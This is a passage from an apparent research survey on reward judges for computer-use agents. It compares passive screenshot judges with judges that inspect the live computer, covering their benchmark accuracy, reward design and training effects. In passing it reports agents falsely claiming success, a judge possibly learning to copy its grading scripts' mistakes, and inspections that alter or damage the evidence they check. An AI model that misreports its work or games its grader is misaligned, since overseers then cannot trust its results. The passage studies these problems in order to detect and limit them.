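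*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this export task as an example. It also describes a successful run that looked like a failure. An agent updated a spreadsheet with a command, but the open window still showed the old values. GPT-5.5 rejected the run when it saw only screenshots and accepted it after reading the file.

The benchmark has 321 desktop runs. For 192 of them, the evidence is in a file that the agent was supposed to produce, and for another 89 it is in a setting or other hidden state. The other 40 can usually be judged from the screen. GPT-5.5 still judged 78.5% of all the runs correctly from the first and last screenshots. Accepting every run would have been right about 53% of the time, so screenshots evidently contain useful hints even when they are not conclusive.

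### Gains over judging from the recording

*ProRe* (2025) proposed a judge that probes the computer after the agent has finished, with one model (the "reasoner") assigning the checks and another (the "actor") carrying them out. VAGEN, which Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, gives both jobs to one prompted model. Its four tools let it view earlier screenshots, run shell commands, run Python code and operate the interface as a user would. It starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are not enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and it inspects the live computer only if those are not enough either.

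Each row of the table compares judges built on the same model. The last row shows the online version of *VeriCUA*, the prompted judge from Sun, Yu and colleagues. The previous section described the version that searches recordings.

| Judge | Model | Accuracy from the recording | Accuracy with live access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAGEN | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% (best passive method) | 92.9% |
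| Interactive Reward Agent | GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| Interactive Reward Agent | Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8% | 85.0% |
| VeriCUA (Sun, Yu and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 73.4% | 79.5% |

VAGEN's figures come from 361 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld tasks. The gain is unlikely to come from favouritism towards that model's own runs, because VAGEN also led on runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent (93.4% against 86.7%). Without its tools for accessing the live computer, VAGEN's agreement with OSWorld's checking scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the level of the best passive method. That drop is similar to the 5.4 points ARM-Thinker gained from tools. Removing control of the interface lowered VAGEN's score by 3.7 points, while removing the shell and Python lowered it by only 1.1.

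Live access can also make a judge better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter. On OSWorld, Sun, Yu and colleagues' judge accepted 13.9% of failures and 71.3% of successes, while the passive judge accepted 27.9% and 75.0%. The live judge's balanced accuracy was about 79%, compared with 74% for the passive judge. Passive judges often accept false claims of success, but this judge must observe the result, such as the contents of a saved file, before it can pass a requirement. It abstains when the evidence is insufficient, and the figures above count abstentions as rejections. It decided 78% of the OSWorld runs and was right on 88.7% of those.

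*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools on search, file, database and office tasks. It measured F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that had succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Allowing more turns of interaction raised F1 on every task type tested. More reasoning did not always help, as GPT-5 mini reached 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting but 73.8 at its highest.

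Access alone is not enough, however. When Shi, Wu and colleagues let Qwen3.6-35B explore the interface without first listing what to check, it accepted far fewer successful runs than it had from screenshots. They suggest that when it found no evidence of success, it concluded that the run had failed. Inspection also uses many more tokens. GPT-5.5 used 3,000 tokens per run from screenshots, but with the full procedure it used a median of about 15,000 and a mean of about 60,000. The mean was higher because a few inspections were very long.

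### Learning what to check and when to stop

A second system called VeriCUA, also from October 2026, trains a judge to make these choices. In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the work between a judge, which they train, and a probe, a separate model they leave unchanged. Below, "VeriCUA" means their system.

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
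2. If all the checks are satisfied, it returns success. If any is violated, it returns failure.
3. Otherwise it sends the unresolved checks to the probe, which operates the live interface for up to 15 steps and returns updated marks with screenshots.
4. The judge reads the new evidence and decides again. It can call the probe at most twice.

In one task, an agent must put the user's speaking notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, had the probe do a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide with missing notes. The probe found one, which proved that the run had failed. This shortcut works only for failed runs, because confirming a success still requires checking every slide.

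A useful check can also specify where to look. In another task, the agent has to disable Presenter Console in LibreOffice Impress. The trained judge directed the probe to Tools and then Options, and the probe confirmed the setting in two steps. With only the condition to check and no location, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

### One attempt for each end state

GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares several attempts at the same problem. This is easy to arrange for an agent, because software can reset the computer to the start of the task. It is harder for a judge, which starts from whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and two computers with identical screens can differ in hidden ways, such as whether a file was saved. The first inspection may also change the state for the next one.

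Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore make one attempt per end state. They adjust its reward much as GRPO does, but use the mean and standard deviation of rewards across a batch of different runs. This makes the training signal noisier than comparing attempts from the same end state would, because a poor choice of checks on an easy run can earn more than a good choice on a hard one. Only averaging over many runs reduces this effect.

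The limit is partly practical. Sun, Yu and colleagues save a snapshot of an Android emulator's end state and start every inspection from it. Cui, Huang and colleagues consider restoring snapshots of whole virtual machines too slow and too storage-intensive for repeated checks.

For testing, Wang, Lu and colleagues replayed each agent's actions and kept only runs that gave the same outcome in six replays and ended on nearly the same screens. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the unstable end states that motivated the training method.

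### What the reward favours

| Verdict | Without the probe | After using the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved or unreadable verdict earns −1.0. Let $p$ be the judge's chance of being right if it decides now, and $q$ its chance after using the probe. The expected rewards are $1.7p - 0.7$ for deciding now and $q - 0.3$ for probing, so probing pays when

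$$q > 1.7p - 0.4$$

If the probe would certainly settle the question ($q = 1$), probing raises the expected reward only when $p$ is below about 82%. A judge that is 85% sure therefore gets a higher expected reward by stopping, even though it could remove the remaining doubt, so the reward sacrifices some accuracy to save computation. Oddly, when $p$ is below about 57%, calling the probe raises the expected reward even if it finds nothing useful, because a wrong verdict is penalized less after a probe.

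### Strategy or scale

The first four columns of results below show agreement with each benchmark's own checking programs. The final column shows the average, recalculated so that every run counts equally.

| Judge | OSWorld, desktop (414 runs) | MobileWorld, phone (100) | WebArena-Verified, web (100) | Mean of the three | All 614 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriCUA, trained, 4 billion parameters | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% | 78.1% |
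| VeriCUA, trained, 1 billion | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% | 74.4% |
| VeriCUA, prompted, 4 billion | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% | 71.7% |
| VeriCUA, prompted, GPT-5.4 | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% | 75.2% |
| ZeroGUI, the best passive method, 4 billion | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% | 65.17% | 68.4% |
| VAGEN, 4 billion | 65.34% | 70.25% | 56.25% | 63.95% | 64.7% |
| VeriCUA, prompted, 1 billion | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% | 51.4% |

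The 4-billion-parameter judges all use Qwen3-VL-4B. Training raised the model's mean agreement by 4.5 points. The trained judge also used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens, depending on the benchmark, than GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its prompt. These figures exclude the judges' own tokens, but a small local judge should still be cheaper to run than GPT-5.4.

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the verification strategy matters more than the verifier's size, because prompted judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 average between 68% and 70%. But on OSWorld, moving from the prompted 4-billion-parameter judge to GPT-5.4 added 8.15 points, about as much as training did (8.27). This gain barely shows in the average because GPT-5.4 did worse than the small judge on the phone and web tasks, which together count for twice as much as OSWorld despite having fewer than half as many runs.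 If every run counts equally, GPT-5.4 beats the prompted 4-billion-parameter judge by 3.5 points and slightly outperforms the trained 1-billion-parameter one. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge still leads, but by 3 points instead of 6.

With only 100 runs, chance could move a phone or web score by 8 to 10 points, so the larger trained judge's gains of 4.0 and 1.25 points on those tasks are weak evidence that its strategy transfers to new environments. The 1-billion-parameter judge's gains of 17 and 22 points are stronger evidence, but some of the improvement may come from learning to return a usable verdict. Its prompted version scored 40.5% on the web tasks, worse than random guessing, probably because unresolved and unreadable verdicts count as wrong.

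Model size also matters for VAGEN, which fell below the best passive method when it ran on the 4-billion-parameter model. The small VeriCUA judges rely on a larger probe, which has 35 billion parameters on the desktop and web tasks and 32 billion on the phone tasks. On OSWorld, however, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge did equally well with a 4-billion-parameter probe (82.07%), so the probe's size does not explain its success there.

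Training on OSWorld gives VeriCUA an advantage over GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. The training runs are separate from the test runs, but they probably cover many of the same tasks, so the judge may have learned where particular settings are. It also learned from the same scripts that grade the test, so it can raise its agreement with them by copying their mistakes. Cui, Huang and colleagues had people recheck the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that OSWorld's scripts had marked as failures, and two annotators agreed that 34 were successes.

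Most of the judge's gain on OSWorld came from imitating another model, Kimi-K2.6, before it learned from its own inspections. Training on about 1,270 of that model's examples raised agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning then added another 2.59 points. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that a judge has to execute checks to learn which ones are worth making, but this judge evidently learned much of its strategy by copying records of real inspections, chosen because their verdicts were correct.

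### The trained judge without its probe

When Wang, Lu and colleagues removed the probe from the trained 4-billion-parameter judge, its agreement on OSWorld fell from 82.00% to 74.09%, still level with that of the prompted judge that had the probe.

The 7.9-point drop probably overstates how much the probe helps. The judge calls the probe only when it cannot decide, and without the probe those runs stay unresolved and count as wrong. The whole gain must come from these runs, so they make up at least 7.9% of the total. If the judge had guessed on them and been right half the time, it would have reached at least 78%, and the probe's advantage would have been 4 points or less.

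A fairer comparison would include a second judge trained from the start to decide without a probe. ARM-Thinker also lacks this control. Other projects have trained such judges, though on different data. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge a run from one screenshot per step, without the agent's reasoning or actions. It was right on 84.7% of their own benchmark, against 75.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro. Training can greatly improve a judge that works without a probe. But many of the failures in this model's training data are recordings of competent runs paired with the wrong instruction, and a judge can spot that mismatch without opening a file.

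### Agents trained on the verdicts

An agent trained with rewards from the trained VeriCUA judge solved 47.14% of 280 OSWorld tasks in at least one of four attempts, up from 43.93% before training, a gain of nine tasks. The same agent reached 45.71% with rewards from prompted VeriCUA and 45.36% with rewards from ZeroGUI, which is four and five fewer tasks than with the trained judge. On 74 tasks that involve several applications, which the agent had not trained on, its score rose from 17.57% to 22.97%, a gain of four tasks.

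Differences this small could come from chance in training. When Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their training runs on OSWorld tasks in *SeekJudge*, test success varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points. They used a different measure and fewer tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The result is also weak evidence about live inspection, because VeriCUA rarely used it. During the agent's training, the trained judge tried to call the probe in only 4.28% of decisions, compared with 5.70% for the prompted one. The trained judge still agreed with the checking programs more often (81.4% against 77.8%) and wrongly rejected fewer successes. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better judgments of the screenshots.

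SeekJudge, a passive judge, has worked well as a reward. It is a trained 9-billion-parameter model that summarises a recording as text, then asks questions about single screenshots until it can decide. Averaged over two agents and three groups of tasks, agents trained with it scored 3.3 points higher on test tasks than agents trained with the benchmark's own scripts, although the scripts gave better results on the training tasks. Interactive judges have also worked well as rewards. Shi, Wu and colleagues' agent reached 34.0% on OSWorld when trained with their judge and 34.9% when trained with scripts. With VAGEN as the reward, UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than with *ProRe*. None of these experiments compares a trained judge that can inspect the computer with an equally trained one that cannot.

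### Inspections that change the computer

An inspection can disturb the evidence it is meant to collect. A judge might close a window with unsaved work, or change a setting while trying to check it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), which covers agents that work through a command line, treats evidence as invalid if the check leaves the finished work in the wrong state. It recommends running risky checks on a copy.

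Shi, Wu and colleagues' results may show such damage. They ran the checking script after each judge finished. The script counted 171 successes among the 321 runs when the judges were passive, but only 152 to 164 when they could use the live computer. Some of the difference may come from replays that did not reproduce the original run exactly. But if a judge breaks a successful result and the script then labels the run a failure, the judge gets credit for rejecting it. Wang, Lu and colleagues avoid this problem in training by recording the outcome before the probe starts.

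Their desktop probe is told not to save, edit or delete anything, but it can still click, type and press keys. If it changes something on its first call, the second call starts from the altered state. When Cui, Huang and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on one computer, they used prompts and a second model to block harmful actions. VAGEN did only slightly worse without these restrictions, which suggests that it seldom damaged important evidence. They still recommend running such judges in a sandbox with limited permissions.

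Sun, Yu and colleagues enforce the restriction in software. Their judge can use only commands from a fixed list, and a program compares digests of the stored data that each plan of checks targets, taken before and after the plan runs. A change elsewhere on the computer could go unnoticed.
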